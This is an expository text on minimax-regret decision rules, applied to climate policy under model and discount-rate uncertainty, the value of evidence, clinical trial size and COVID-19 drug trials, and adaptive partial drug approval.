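Some policies affect everyone however the planner assigns them. Governments could tax some carbon emitters and not others, but everyone would share the resulting climate. Governments can still vary the strength of the policy, and minimax regret may then choose an intermediate strength.

Suppose a planner can set a policy's strength anywhere from 0 to 1. The ideal strength is either 0.2 or 0.8, and welfare falls with the square of the distance from the ideal. Choosing 0.2 or 0.8 risks a regret of 0.6 squared, or 0.36. Choosing 0.5 gives a regret of 0.09 in either case, which is the smallest possible maximum, so the minimax regret choice is 0.5 even though it is ideal in neither case.

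An expected-welfare planner would also choose an intermediate strength here, the average of 0.2 and 0.8 weighted by their probabilities. The two rules therefore differ less in this example than they did in dividing people between A and B. Both results depend on losses growing gradually with the size of the error. They would not hold if half-measures achieved nothing, as with a flood wall built to half the necessary height, or if exposing part of a population to a danger risked the whole loss.

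Drug dosing is a medical example, because trials usually compare only a few doses. Manski assumes that a higher dose never makes a drug less effective and never reduces its side effects, so results at the tested doses put bounds on results at untested ones. A doctor who treats one patient must choose a single dose. When Manski calculated the minimax-regret dose for small sets of possible doses, it was sometimes one that no trial had tested. Standard practice treats each dose in a trial as a separate treatment, so the trial results alone would give the doctor no grounds for choosing an untested dose.

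### Climate policy with six models

*Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) applies minimax regret to the choice of how fast to cut carbon emissions. Climate models share the same basic physics but represent processes such as cloud formation differently, so they project different amounts of warming. Researchers often average the projections, sometimes giving more weight to models that match past climate better. Manski and colleagues object that equal weights lack a compelling basis, and that models that fit the past better have not been shown to predict the future better. They instead treat the list of models as the state space.

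Their study uses six models, and summarises each by the warming it projects per trillion tonnes of carbon emitted. The planner chooses among six paths of emission cuts, each of which would be cheapest if one particular model were correct. Cost is the sum of what the cuts cost and what the remaining warming costs. Both components grow with the square of their size, and the study discounts future costs at 5 percent a year. Regret is the extra cost of following a path designed for the wrong model. The study's regrets for its central cost estimates give the following maximums:

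| Model the path is designed for | Warming per trillion tonnes (°C) | Largest regret | Correct model in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFDL | 1.57 | 0.066 | MIROC |
| BCC | 1.86 | 0.027 | MIROC |
| FIO | 1.94 | 0.021 | MIROC |
| Hadley | 2.29 | 0.034 | GFDL |
| IPSL | 2.36 | 0.041 | GFDL |
| MIROC | 2.44 | 0.049 | GFDL |

Minimax regret selects the path designed for the FIO model, which is neither the weakest nor the strongest. The most this path could lose under any model is 0.0207, which is small compared with the total cost of 0.554 that even the best path would incur if MIROC were correct. The working-paper version of the study reports a minimax regret of 0.0175, but that is the most any of the six paths could lose if FIO were correct. Under the paper's own definition, the figure should be 0.0207, the FIO path's largest regret across all the models.

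Maximin selects the MIROC path because costs are highest if MIROC is correct, and this path minimizes them in that case. It costs 0.021 less than the FIO path if MIROC is correct, but 0.040 more if GFDL is correct, because it requires heavy spending to prevent warming that, under GFDL, would not have occurred.

The planner in this study could not choose a path between those designed for two models. Manski and colleagues acknowledge that the true minimax-regret path might not be optimal under any of the six models, as with the strength of 0.5 above. The table suggests that this is the case, because the FIO path does worst when warming is high and the Hadley path does worst when it is low. A path somewhat stronger than FIO's would therefore probably have a smaller maximum regret than either. The analysis also assumes that one of the six models is correct. If the climate were more sensitive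 than MIROC projects, the regret from choosing the FIO path could exceed every value in the table.

### Adding uncertainty about the discount rate

The 2021 study fixed the discount rate, the annual rate at which a planner reduces the weight of future costs. This rate strongly affects climate policy. At 1 percent a year, a cost of 100 a century from now counts as about 37 today, and at 7 percent it counts as about 0.1. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) therefore treat the discount rate as another unknown in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*.

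Part of this uncertainty is about values. A standard formula, due to the economist Frank Ramsey, sets

discount rate = ρ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, which is a matter of fact even if nobody can predict it. The other two terms express moral judgments. A higher ρ gives less weight to people's welfare because they live later, and a higher η gives less weight to extra consumption for people who are richer. The economist Nicholas Stern used a ρ of 0.1 percent and concluded that governments should cut emissions quickly, whereas William Nordhaus used 3 percent and favoured slower cuts. DeCanio and colleagues argue against settling such disputes by picking one rate or averaging several.

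The study combines the six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent, to make 42 states. The planner compares 43 policies, which are the best path for each state and a policy of no cuts. Costs are expressed as percentages of the present value of future world output. With central cost estimates, the path designed for the IPSL model and a 2 percent discount rate has the smallest maximum regret, 0.273 percent. Making no cuts has a maximum regret of 44.2 percent.

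The chosen path balances two opposite errors, much as the formula for dividing people does. If the right discount rate is 1 percent and the climate is as sensitive as MIROC projects, the cuts are too small and the regret is 0.273. If the right rate is 4 percent and the climate is as insensitive as GFDL projects, the cuts are too large and the regret is 0.270. Maximin selects the best path for the first case alone, because every path costs most when the discount rate is lowest and the climate most sensitive. That path has a maximum regret of 0.526, almost twice that of the minimax regret path.

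DeCanio and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine combinations of abatement and damage costs. Minimax regret selected a path designed for a 2 percent discount rate every time, and they recommend a rate of about that size for climate policy. In seven of the nine cases, the selected path keeps peak warming below 2°C relative to 1900–1910 even if the most sensitive model is correct. Under that model, warming peaks at 2.2°C and 2.7°C in the other two cases, both of which have the highest abatement costs.

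Minimax regret chooses a rate near the bottom of the range because errors are far larger at low discount rates, where distant damage still counts. With the Hadley model and a 5 percent rate, doing nothing costs 0.79 percent of future output, compared with 0.51 percent under the best path. At a 1 percent rate, the figures are 42.02 and 3.51 percent. Minimax regret depends on the largest error, so low rates influence the result more than high ones.

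The recommendation therefore depends on where the list of rates begins. DeCanio and colleagues included 1 percent as a stand-in for zero, at which their model has no solution. If the list began at 2 percent, the path for a 3 percent rate and the Hadley model would have the smallest maximum regret, 0.133, based on the regrets they report. So the reported support for 2 percent depends on treating 1 percent as a rate that might be right, which was part of the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus.

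It also complicates DeCanio and colleagues' suggestion that minimax regret could build consensus. They argue that people with different values might accept a policy that limits how far it falls short by anyone's standards. But the calculation treats 1 percent of output at a low discount rate as equal to 1 percent at a high one. Someone who favours a 7 percent rate could fairly object that this gives the other side's complaints more weight from the start.

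Other simplifications affect the numbers. Both studies start from a scenario with very high emissions, and they allow cuts to exceed emissions in later centuries. That would require removing carbon from the air on a scale that DeCanio and colleagues call highly speculative. Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning under Uncertainty*, adds that measuring welfare by world output ignores how losses are distributed among people. Both studies also fix the whole path of cuts at the outset and don't revise it as knowledge improves, so neither estimates the value of better climate research.

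## How much is evidence worth to a minimax-regret planner?

A minimax-regret planner values a study by how much it lowers the smallest maximum regret the planner can achieve. In the running example, policy A yields 0.5 in every state and policy B yields between 0.2 and 0.9. Without evidence, the planner gives B to 57 percent of people and can lose at most 0.171. A study that showed which policy was better would remove that loss, so it would be worth 0.171. Even a trial of B on ten patients would be worth 0.144. A planner who uses maximin would place no value on either study.

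### The value of ruling out states

Ruling out states cannot raise the smallest achievable maximum regret, because the planner can always keep the original allocation, and its largest regret cannot rise when the list of states gets shorter. Manski gives a formula for the improvement. It applies to a planner who learns the *sampling distribution*, meaning everything that unlimited data from a given source could show. As before, M(A) is the largest amount by which A beats B in any state, and M(B) is the largest amount by which B beats A. Let m(A) and m(B) be the same quantities for the states that remain possible. For a planner who can divide people between the policies,

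value of learning = M(A) × M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)] − m(A) × m(B) / [m(A) + m(B)]

The second term is zero if one policy is at least as good as the other in every remaining state. Manski subtracts in the opposite order, so his version, the change in regret, is never positive. The formula also gives an upper bound on the value of a finite sample from the same source, since someone who knew the sampling distribution could simulate such samples.

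The formula gives the improvement after a particular result. Before the result is known, evidence that rules out states with certainty is worth only the smallest improvement any result could bring.

Suppose a study would reveal only whether B's welfare exceeds 0.6. If it does, B is better than A in every remaining state and regret falls to zero. If it does not, B lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so A can be better by up to 0.3 and B by up to 0.1. The planner then gives B to 25 percent of people, and the largest regret is 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.075. Before the result is known, the study is worth 0.171 − 0.075, or about 0.096.

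Moving the dividing line changes the value considerably:

| Study reveals whether B exceeds | B's range after the less helpful result | Largest regret after that result | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.133 | 0.038 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | either side of 0.5 | 0 | 0.171 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.096 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.150 | 0.021 |

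A study that shows only whether B is better than A is worth as much as one that measures B exactly. A study that separates excellent results from good ones is worth little, because its less helpful result leaves the choice almost as open as before.

The same method gives the value of tracing missing patients. In the earlier example, B's range was 0.7 wide because the agency had lost track of 70 percent of the people it treated. Tracing half of them would narrow the range to 0.35. The least helpful result would centre that range on A's value of 0.5, which would happen if about 36 percent of the traced patients had recovered. Each policy could then be better by up to 0.175, and the largest regret would be 0.0875. Tracing half of the missing patients is therefore worth about 0.084 in advance. Tracing a quarter of them is worth 0.040 and tracing three quarters 0.128, so the value rises almost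 in proportion to the share the agency finds.

Evidence is worth more to a planner who must give everyone the same policy, because dividing people between the policies already protects against part of the loss that evidence would prevent. Without a study, this planner adopts B and risks a regret of 0.3. If the study showed that B does not exceed 0.6, the planner would keep A, with a largest regret of 0.1. The study is therefore worth 0.2 to this planner, compared with 0.096 to one who can divide people between the policies. Full knowledge is worth 0.3, compared with 0.171.

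### From regret to a price

These values are also the largest welfare loss the planner would accept in exchange for the evidence. Suppose the study that draws the line at 0.6 lowers welfare by c in every state. The best achievable welfare stays the same, so regret rises by c in every state. The largest regret is then 0.075 + c with the study and 0.171 without it, so the planner should run the study only if c is below 0.096. If the loss varied between states, the planner would have to add it to the regret in each state before looking for the largest.

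If welfare is the share of patients who recover, 0.096 is about 96 recoveries per 1,000 patients. An agency that will treat 10,000 patients should therefore be willing to spend as much on a study as it would on 960 additional recoveries. A study's cost usually depends little on how many people the policy will affect, so the same study can be well worth buying for a national health service but not for a small clinic.

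Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of research design for policy choice, suggests imagining that a government must compensate everyone who receives the wrong policy for what they lost. Maximum regret is then the largest bill the government could expect, and the value of a study is the reduction in that bill. Opocher adds that the compensation may not be a real quantity, because many losses have no monetary value and perhaps nobody will ever identify the mistake.

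Full knowledge cannot be worth more than 0.171 to a planner who maximises expected welfare, whatever probabilities that planner holds, because the 57 percent allocation is available without a study and never falls more than 0.171 short of the best result. It is worth exactly 0.171 to a planner who believes that only the two ends of B's range are possible and that the good end has a probability of three sevenths. For that planner, A and B have the same expected welfare of 0.5, and full knowledge raises it to 0.671. If the two ends are equally likely, full knowledge is worth 0.15, and if the good end has a probability of 90 percent, it is worth only 0.03.

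A minimax-regret planner values full knowledge as highly as the expected-welfare planner who has most to gain from it. This value is reasonable if the planner has no credible probabilities, but anyone with good reason to think that B is probably better would consider it too high. Partial evidence can be worth less to the minimax-regret planner than to an expected-welfare planner. An expected-welfare planner who thinks only the two ends are possible would treat the study at 0.6 as conclusive and might value it at up to 0.171. The minimax-regret planner values it at 0.096, because B might be 0.55, in which case the study would not show that B beats A.

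### Errors weighted by what they cost

Most evidence comes from samples, which can mislead, so regret is the probability of a wrong choice times the loss it causes. A larger difference between policies makes a wrong choice more harmful but less likely, so regret is highest when the difference is moderate.

Suppose the agency gives B to ten patients, follows all of them to the end, and knows that A's recovery rate is 0.5. It could use the results in several ways:

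| Plan | Largest regret | True recovery rate on B in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the trial and give B to 57 percent | 0.171 | 0.2 or 0.9 |
| Adopt B if more than five recover, and divide people equally if exactly five do | 0.027 | about 0.38 or 0.62 |
| Adopt B only if at least nine recover | 0.191 | about 0.77 |
| Adopt B only if all ten recover | 0.281 | about 0.85 |

The second plan is the minimax-regret rule for this trial. It cuts the largest regret from 0.171 to 0.027, so data from ten patients provide more than four fifths of the value of full knowledge. The third plan is a conventional one-sided significance test. It adopts B only when a result that good would have at most a 5 percent chance of occurring if B were no better than A. Its largest regret is higher than if the trial were ignored, because it usually keeps A even when B would cure three quarters of patients.

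In a *significance test*, researchers start from the hypothesis that the new treatment is no better than the old one, and reject it only if the data would be surprising under that hypothesis. They conventionally limit the chance of wrongly rejecting it to 5 percent, and accept a 10 to 20 percent chance of missing a real improvement of some specified size. These limits differ for the two kinds of error and don't reflect how much patients lose from either.

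For two treatments with unknown recovery rates, the natural alternative is the *empirical success rule*, which picks the treatment with the better average result in the trial. Jörg Stoye showed in 2009 that it minimises maximum regret when outcomes are binary and the trial gives each treatment to the same number of patients. A similar rule works when a coin toss assigns each patient to a treatment. The planner adds the successes on the new treatment to the failures on the old one, and adopts the new treatment if the total exceeds half the number of patients. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) proves that this rule's regret depends only on the size of the difference between the two recovery rates, not on which treatment is better or how high the rates are.

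### Trials of COVID-19 drugs

Early in the pandemic, Cao and colleagues tested the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir in hospital patients with severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. Mortality was 5.8 percentage points lower with the drugs, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 17.3 points lower to 5.7 points higher. Because the interval included zero, Cao and colleagues concluded that the drugs had no benefit beyond standard care.

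Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, calculated what would happen if clinicians chose treatments on the basis of trials like this one. Their illustration holds mortality under standard care at 25 percent. For each possible mortality rate on the new drug, it compares a two-sided 5 percent test with the empirical success rule:

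| Mortality on the new drug | Wrong choices with the test | Regret with the test | Wrong choices with empirical success | Regret with empirical success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.02% | 0.0000 | 5.7% | 0.0057 |
| 30% | 0.3% | 0.0002 | 20.4% | 0.0102 |
| 20% | 86.8% | 0.0434 | 21.2% | 0.0106 |
| 15% | 57.4% | 0.0574 | 4.2% | 0.0042 |
| 10% | 18.9% | 0.0284 | 0.3% | 0.0004 |

If the new drug cut mortality from 25 to 15 percent, clinicians using the test would still reject it after 57 percent of trials, causing an expected 5.7 avoidable deaths per 100 patients. Clinicians using the empirical success rule would adopt a harmful drug more often than those using the test, but they would adopt one that raised mortality by ten percentage points after fewer than 6 percent of trials.

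Across all possible pairs of mortality rates, with 100 patients per arm, the largest regret is 0.071 with the test and 0.012 with empirical success. A trial would need about 4,000 patients per arm to reduce the test's largest regret to 0.012. The worst cases occur at mortality rates near 50 or 60 percent, which were implausible for these patients. Opocher mentions the common complaint that the result of a worst-case method may depend on a state nobody expects. That makes little difference here, because the two rules differ almost as much at realistic mortality rates.

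Manski and Tetenov also consider a trial modelled on Britain's Recovery Trial, with 500 patients on standard care and 250 on each of four drugs. Suppose mortality is 25 percent under standard care and 15, 20, 30 and 35 percent on the drugs. A standard test adjusted for multiple comparisons selects the best drug in 71 percent of trials and leaves patients on standard care in 26 percent. The empirical success rule selects the best drug in 93 percent of trials, and its regret is 0.0035, compared with 0.0275 for the test.

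The usual argument for significance tests is that a new treatment should bear the burden of proof. Manski and Tetenov reply that standard care for COVID-19 had developed in an emergency, and no trials had shown that it worked well. They also argue that a trial is ethical only if researchers do not expect the new treatment to be worse, in which case neither treatment deserves the benefit of the doubt. But they limit this argument to trials that are free of financial conflicts of interest and report all the outcomes that matter to patients. A regulator who approved every drug with a slightly better average would give companies a reason to run small trials of poor drugs and hope for a lucky result, an incentive that regret calculated for a single trial does not include.

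### How large a trial needs to be

Researchers usually set the size of a trial with a *power calculation*. They choose a difference worth detecting and enrol enough patients to give a significance test a high chance of detecting it, typically 80 or 90 percent. In *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules* (2015), Manski and Tetenov propose choosing the size according to maximum regret instead. They presented the proposal to medical researchers in *Sufficient Trial Size to Inform Clinical Practice* (2016).

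A decision rule is *ε-optimal*, or near-optimal, if its expected welfare is within ε of the best achievable welfare in every state, which means that its maximum regret is at most ε. The planner chooses an acceptable ε and then looks for the smallest trial that achieves it. For two treatments with binary outcomes, the required numbers of patients per arm are:

| Largest acceptable regret (ε) | Empirical success | One-sided 5% test | One-sided 1% test |
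|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 | 7,963 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 382 | 879 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 | 310 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 33 | 79 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 16 | 35 |

The first few patients reduce maximum regret far more than later ones. A planner who knows nothing about either treatment would divide people equally between them and have a maximum regret of 0.5. Testing each treatment on one patient cuts this to 0.125. In larger trials, maximum regret is about 0.12 divided by the square root of the number of patients per arm, so halving it takes four times as many patients.

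A trial needs 1,236 patients per arm to detect a difference of 5 percentage points with a 5 percent test and 80 percent power. If clinicians then follow the test, maximum regret is 0.0167. With the empirical success rule, about 50 patients per arm would give nearly the same maximum regret. A power calculation gives no direct guide to maximum regret because it considers only one size of difference. In a trial designed to detect a difference of 10 points, regret at that difference is about 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, but maximum regret is 0.034 because the test misses smaller differences more often.

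The sample size a trial needs depends heavily on the choice of ε. Manski and Tetenov suggest using the smallest difference that clinicians consider important. This standard is lenient because it allows the average loss from choosing the wrong treatment to be as large as that difference. One trial of blood pressure drugs treated 15 percentage points as the smallest important difference. With that ε and only two drugs, one patient per arm would be enough, which few clinicians would accept. A planner could avoid the problem by weighing regret against the cost of the trial.

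For example, suppose 100,000 future patients will receive whichever treatment the trial favours, and enrolling one more patient in each arm costs as much as one life is worth to the planner. With n patients per arm, the largest total loss in lives is about

0.12 × 100,000 / √n + n

This is smallest at about 330 patients per arm. With a million future patients, the best size is about 1,530. The best size grows more slowly than the population, in proportion to its two-thirds power.

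Exact calculations become harder with more treatments or with outcomes other than success and failure. Manski and Tetenov therefore derive trial sizes that are guaranteed to be large enough for any outcome with known upper and lower limits. With two treatments and outcomes between 0 and 1, the guarantee requires about 0.184/ε² patients per arm. When ε is 0.01, this is 1,840, more than ten times the exact figure of 145 for binary outcomes. In the blood pressure trial, which compared seven drugs, 81 patients per arm would have met the 0.15 standard, and the trial enrolled between 178 and 188.

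All these figures assume that trial patients respond the same way as patients treated later. If some later patients could never have joined the trial, and nothing is known about how they respond, the maximum regret that this method can guarantee is no lower than their share of the population. If they make up 5 percent of patients, the method cannot guarantee a regret below 0.05, however large the trial is.

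Side effects also change how large a trial needs to be. Manski and Tetenov (2019), in *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment*, reconsider a melanoma trial that compared removing lymph nodes with monitoring them by ultrasound. Removal can cause lymphedema, a chronic swelling, which they count as a loss of one fifth of the welfare of a patient who survives without it. The trial's investigators had accepted a 17 percent chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, which implies an acceptable regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Meeting that standard would have taken 244 patients per arm, or 200 if survival were the only outcome that mattered. The investigators enrolled 971 and 968.

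Manski and Tetenov note that smaller trials cost less, recruit faster and leave patients available to test more treatments. Their comparison applies to clinicians choosing between treatments already in use. They acknowledge that people designing trials for drug approval may also have to consider legal requirements and the incentives of the companies that run the trials.

### When the average hides bad luck

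The regret in these calculations is an average over all the samples a trial might produce. Two rules with the same average can differ in how often they lead to a serious mistake. In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023) give the example of a treatment that succeeds 100 times and fails 99 times, when the status quo is equivalent to an even split. The empirical success rule gives everyone the treatment, but if one success had been a failure, it would give the treatment to nobody.

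One proposal is to average the square of regret, so that one large loss counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. The best rule then always divides people between the treatments, in proportions that depend on the strength of the evidence. With 100 successes and 99 failures, it gives the treatment to about 54 percent of people. If one success becomes a failure, the share falls to 46 percent.

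This protection raises average regret. Suppose the treatment's true effect is 1 and the planner sees a single estimate with a standard error of 1. Empirical success makes the wrong choice 16 percent of the time and loses the full 1 when it does. The divided rule loses more than 0.95 only 1.4 percent of the time, but its average regret is 0.21, compared with 0.16 for empirical success. Planners who care only about average welfare across many decisions have no reason to use the divided rule, though those who will make one irreversible decision may prefer it.

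Significance tests do badly on both measures. The empirical success rule needs 40 percent more observations than the divided rule to match its mean squared regret, and a significance test needs 1,100 percent more.

### When to stop collecting data

A planner often has some data already and must decide whether to act on them or pay for more. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald showed that a test which checks the data as they arrive needs fewer observations on average than one with a fixed sample size. His test did not weigh the cost of an observation against the loss from a wrong decision. In 1963 the statistician Francis Anscombe proposed stopping a clinical trial at the point that minimises regret, counting both the trial patients who receive the worse treatment and the later patients who receive it if the trial misleads. As *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (2017) explains,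 this approach minimises expected regret. It therefore needs a probability distribution for the treatment's effect, which a planner facing ambiguity doesn't have.

The economist Karun Adusumilli solved a worst-case version in which observations arrive continuously and each has a cost. The planner stops when the estimated difference between the treatments, multiplied by the number of observations, passes a threshold, so a large difference ends the experiment quickly. The result doesn't carry over directly to data that arrive in batches, because applying the continuous rule at fixed intervals does not minimise maximum regret.

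Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, study the simplest case with batches. A planner has one estimate of a policy's effect and can adopt the policy, reject it, or pay a fixed cost for one more study and then decide. Under the minimax-regret rule, the planner adopts the policy if the estimate is high enough, rejects it if the estimate is low enough, and pays for the second study if the estimate falls in between. This middle range shrinks as the cost of the study rises. When the cost is prohibitive, the planner adopts the policy if the estimate is positive, as under the empirical success rule.

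Each estimate therefore has a break-even cost, above which the planner should decide at once. Epanomeritakis and Viviano call it the *A-value*, short for abstention value. Suppose the first estimate is zero and a second study would be equally precise. At the break-even cost, the worst case is a true effect of about 0.75 standard errors in either direction. A planner who decides immediately has to guess, with an expected loss of about 0.38 standard errors. The second study cuts that to 0.17, so it is worth up to about 0.21 standard errors.

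The A-value falls as the first estimate moves away from zero, just as a p-value does. Unlike a p-value, it also depends on the scale of the uncertainty. If two estimates have the same p-value but one has a standard error one tenth as large, the planner should pay one tenth as much to follow up the more precise estimate, assuming that each follow-up study is as precise as the original. This is because the effects that remain in doubt are one tenth as large, and so is the loss from a mistake.

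Epanomeritakis and Viviano apply the method to 42 evaluations of programmes that give people cash. For a $10 million rollout, with benefits measured as one year of extra consumption, the median break-even cost of a follow-up study is about $3,500, but the mean is $310,000. If each follow-up costs $500,000, it is worth running for only three programmes. An agency with a fixed research budget should fund the studies with the highest A-value per dollar. Choosing the ten programmes with the highest p-values or the largest standard errors would give a different list, and some of the differences are worth up to $168,000.

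The calculation leaves out what people lose while they wait for the second study. That loss depends on the unknown effect, so the planner could not treat it as a fixed amount. Epanomeritakis and Viviano consider the omission reasonable when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy. Including the loss could reverse the conclusion in an epidemic or for a policy that has to start by a certain date.

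### Finding the rule when there is no formula

Economists have exact minimax-regret rules for only a few kinds of trial, most of them with two treatments and equal numbers of patients on each. For other designs, the planner needs a computer to find a good rule. The search is difficult because a rule must specify an action for every possible trial result, so there are many rules to consider.

Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, treat the problem as a game. The planner chooses a rule to make regret small, and an imaginary opponent, "nature", chooses the state to make it large. The two take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's record of past moves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a finite game of this kind, the players' records converge on a solution.

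In the A/B choice, the planner starts with B, and nature replies with the state where B yields 0.2. The planner's best reply is A. After one choice of each, the planner would lose more in the state where B is at its best and yields 0.9, so nature switches to that state. The planner's first seven moves are B, A, B, A, B, A and B. Four of the seven are B, which matches the 57 percent share that the formula gave. Later moves change the share by smaller and smaller amounts.

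The method also shows how close the answer is at each step. The true minimum cannot be higher than the largest regret of the planner's record. Nature's record works like a set of probabilities, and the true minimum cannot be lower than the lowest expected regret the planner could achieve against it. After six moves each in the example, these upper and lower bounds are 0.2 and 0.15, and the correct value is 0.171.

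Guggenberger and Huang test the method on a trial with 300 patients per arm, for which the correct answer is known. Even after they use symmetry to narrow the search, the number of possible rules has more than 13,000 digits. A desktop computer took 51 minutes to find a rule with a maximum regret of 0.006939, compared with the correct minimum of 0.006940. The computed regret can be slightly too low because the program checks nature's options only on a grid.

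The search is fast because the planner never has to compare all the rules. Given the probabilities from nature's record, the best reply is to choose, for each possible trial result, the treatment with the higher expected outcome. Earlier methods had to evaluate every rule, or every state for a given rule, at each step. This search can also handle arms of unequal size, several new treatments compared with an old one, and prior knowledge that excludes some states. If outcomes are not simply success or failure, the planner can convert each one with a weighted coin toss, so that an outcome of 0.7 counts as a success with probability 0.7.

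A rival method, *mirror descent*, which Aradillas Fernández and colleagues applied to the problem in 2024, gradually adjusts the planner's weights on the different rules. It has a known limit on the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy, while Guggenberger and Huang have no such limit for their method. Both methods search through the possible states to find nature's best reply, and the work grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities that define a state. A planner who is unsure about two recovery rates can compute a good rule on an ordinary computer, but one who is unsure about a dozen facts would first have to simplify the problem.

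## How does learning build up when decisions are repeated?

A planner who faces the same choice for one group after another can use the results from earlier groups to treat later ones. Under *adaptive minimax regret*, the planner applies minimax regret afresh to each new group, using whatever is known by then. Manski (2007) proposed this procedure in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* for choices between an established treatment and a new one whose effects take years to appear.

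### Three successive groups

Suppose a new group of patients arrives each year and policies A and B are treatments. A's recovery rate is 0.5. Recovery on B can take several years, and at the start the planner knows only that at least 20 percent of patients will recover on it and at least 10 percent will not. B's recovery rate is therefore between 0.2 and 0.9, and the planner gives B to about 57 percent of the first group.

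A year later, 40 percent of the patients on B have recovered for good, 30 percent have died, and the rest are still ill. B's range is now 0.4 to 0.7. After another year, 55 percent have recovered and 35 percent have died, which narrows the range to 0.55 to 0.65. The groups are large enough for the planner to ignore sampling error.

| Group | Range for B | Share given B | Largest regret for this group | Average welfare if B's true rate is 0.6 |
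|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 to 0.9 | 57% | 0.171 | 0.557 |
| Second | 0.4 to 0.7 | 67% | 0.067 | 0.567 |
| Third | 0.55 to 0.65 | 100% | 0 | 0.6 |

A larger share of the second group gets B even though B's best possible result has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7. The most B could gain over A has halved, from 0.4 to 0.2, but the most it could lose has fallen by two thirds, from 0.3 to 0.1. Different results could have lowered that share, for example to 20 percent if B's range had narrowed to between 0.3 and 0.55.

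Good early results can also lower the share of patients given a new treatment. In one of Manski's examples, patients with a life-threatening disease live an average of 3.5 of the next five years on the old treatment. Nothing is known about the new treatment, so its average could be anything from 0 to 5 years, and the planner gives it to 30 percent of the first group. In the first year, 10 percent of patients on the new treatment die, half the rate on the old one, yet the share for the next group falls to 28 percent. The deaths rule out the best case, in which everyone survives, and the planner does not assume that a treatment with a good first year will have good later years. The share then rises to 35, 50 and 98 percent, and reaches 100 percent in the fifth year.

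### Evidence as a by-product

The planner divides the first group to limit that group's own regret, and would still assign 57 percent of it to B if no other group were ever going to arrive. The evidence about B is a by-product. Manski stresses that the procedure does not sacrifice one group's welfare for later ones.

A planner who gives everyone A gets no such evidence. Maximin does this in the example because B's lowest possible value is below 0.5. If B's true rate is 0.6, each group then loses 0.1, and no evidence arrives to correct the mistake. After ten groups the total loss is 1.0. Under adaptive minimax regret it is 0.076, all from the first two groups. A planner who maximises each group's expected welfare separately can get stuck in the same way if B's expected value is below 0.5. Under adaptive minimax regret, the planner always tries B on someone if it might be better than A. If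 B cannot be better, nobody gets it, but there is also nothing useful to learn.

Learning about B requires only that somebody receives it, so dividing the group is not always necessary. Manski extends the x-pox example to a disease that arrives in two waves. He argues that the second wave strengthens the case for dividing the first, because the first wave's results show how to save everyone in the second. But exactly one of the two treatments works, so giving everyone in the first wave the same treatment would be just as informative, and the reason to divide that wave is still to avoid losing everyone in it.

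The claim that nobody is asked to sacrifice also depends on judging each group's treatment by minimax regret. A planner who maximized expected welfare and thought B's two extreme values equally likely would prefer to give B to the whole first group, and would see dividing the group as a sacrifice.

Manski (2008) says in *Adaptive partial policy innovation* that the procedure also maximises learning over time. This is plausible when groups are very large, because a small share of a huge group gives as much information about average results as a large share. But the procedure may still not make the best use of the evidence. Manski warned in 2007 that treating each group separately need not minimise the largest regret summed over all the groups.

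Suppose there are two groups, and the first group's results will show only whether B's value exceeds 0.6. If it does not, B's value lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and adaptive minimax regret gives B to 25 percent of the second group. If B is worth 0.2, the total regret across the two groups is 0.171 + 0.075 = 0.246. A planner who considered both groups at once could instead give the second group only A unless B's value exceeds 0.6, and the largest total regret would then be 0.171.

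This second plan does better overall because the first group has already suffered the loss in the state where B is worst, so the planner avoids adding to it. But it raises the second group's own largest regret from 0.075 to 0.1, so a planner who reapplied minimax regret when treating that group would want to abandon the plan.

### Comparison with a conventional trial

Dividing a population at random is itself a randomised experiment, but it differs from conventional trials in its size and in the outcomes it measures. Manski notes that in a trial for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), two or three thousand people typically receive the new drug, when hundreds of thousands or millions may have the disease. Under adaptive minimax regret, the planner can give the drug to any share of the patient population. The planner also tracks the outcome that matters for as long as it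 takes to appear, whereas conventional trials often stop earlier and use a *surrogate outcome*, such as cholesterol levels in place of heart attacks.

After a conventional trial, whether the new drug stays off the market or becomes available to everyone usually depends on a significance test. Under adaptive minimax regret, the share of patients who get the drug changes as evidence comes in.

The difference matters most while the planner is waiting for evidence. The last phase of trials before FDA approval usually takes about three years, during which nearly all patients get the old treatment. With the original range for B, each year's group could lose up to 0.4 if everyone gets the old treatment, compared with 0.171 if the planner divides the group between the two treatments. Longer trials would give better evidence but prolong the wait, which is one reason drug companies and patients have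 resisted them.

Manski proposes partial approval, in which the FDA would let the company sell a limited quantity of the drug during a long trial and would renew the licence as results came in. An expert board would set the range of plausible effects, and the adaptive formula would determine the quantity. Once the trial had measured the outcomes of real interest, the FDA would make a final decision on approval.

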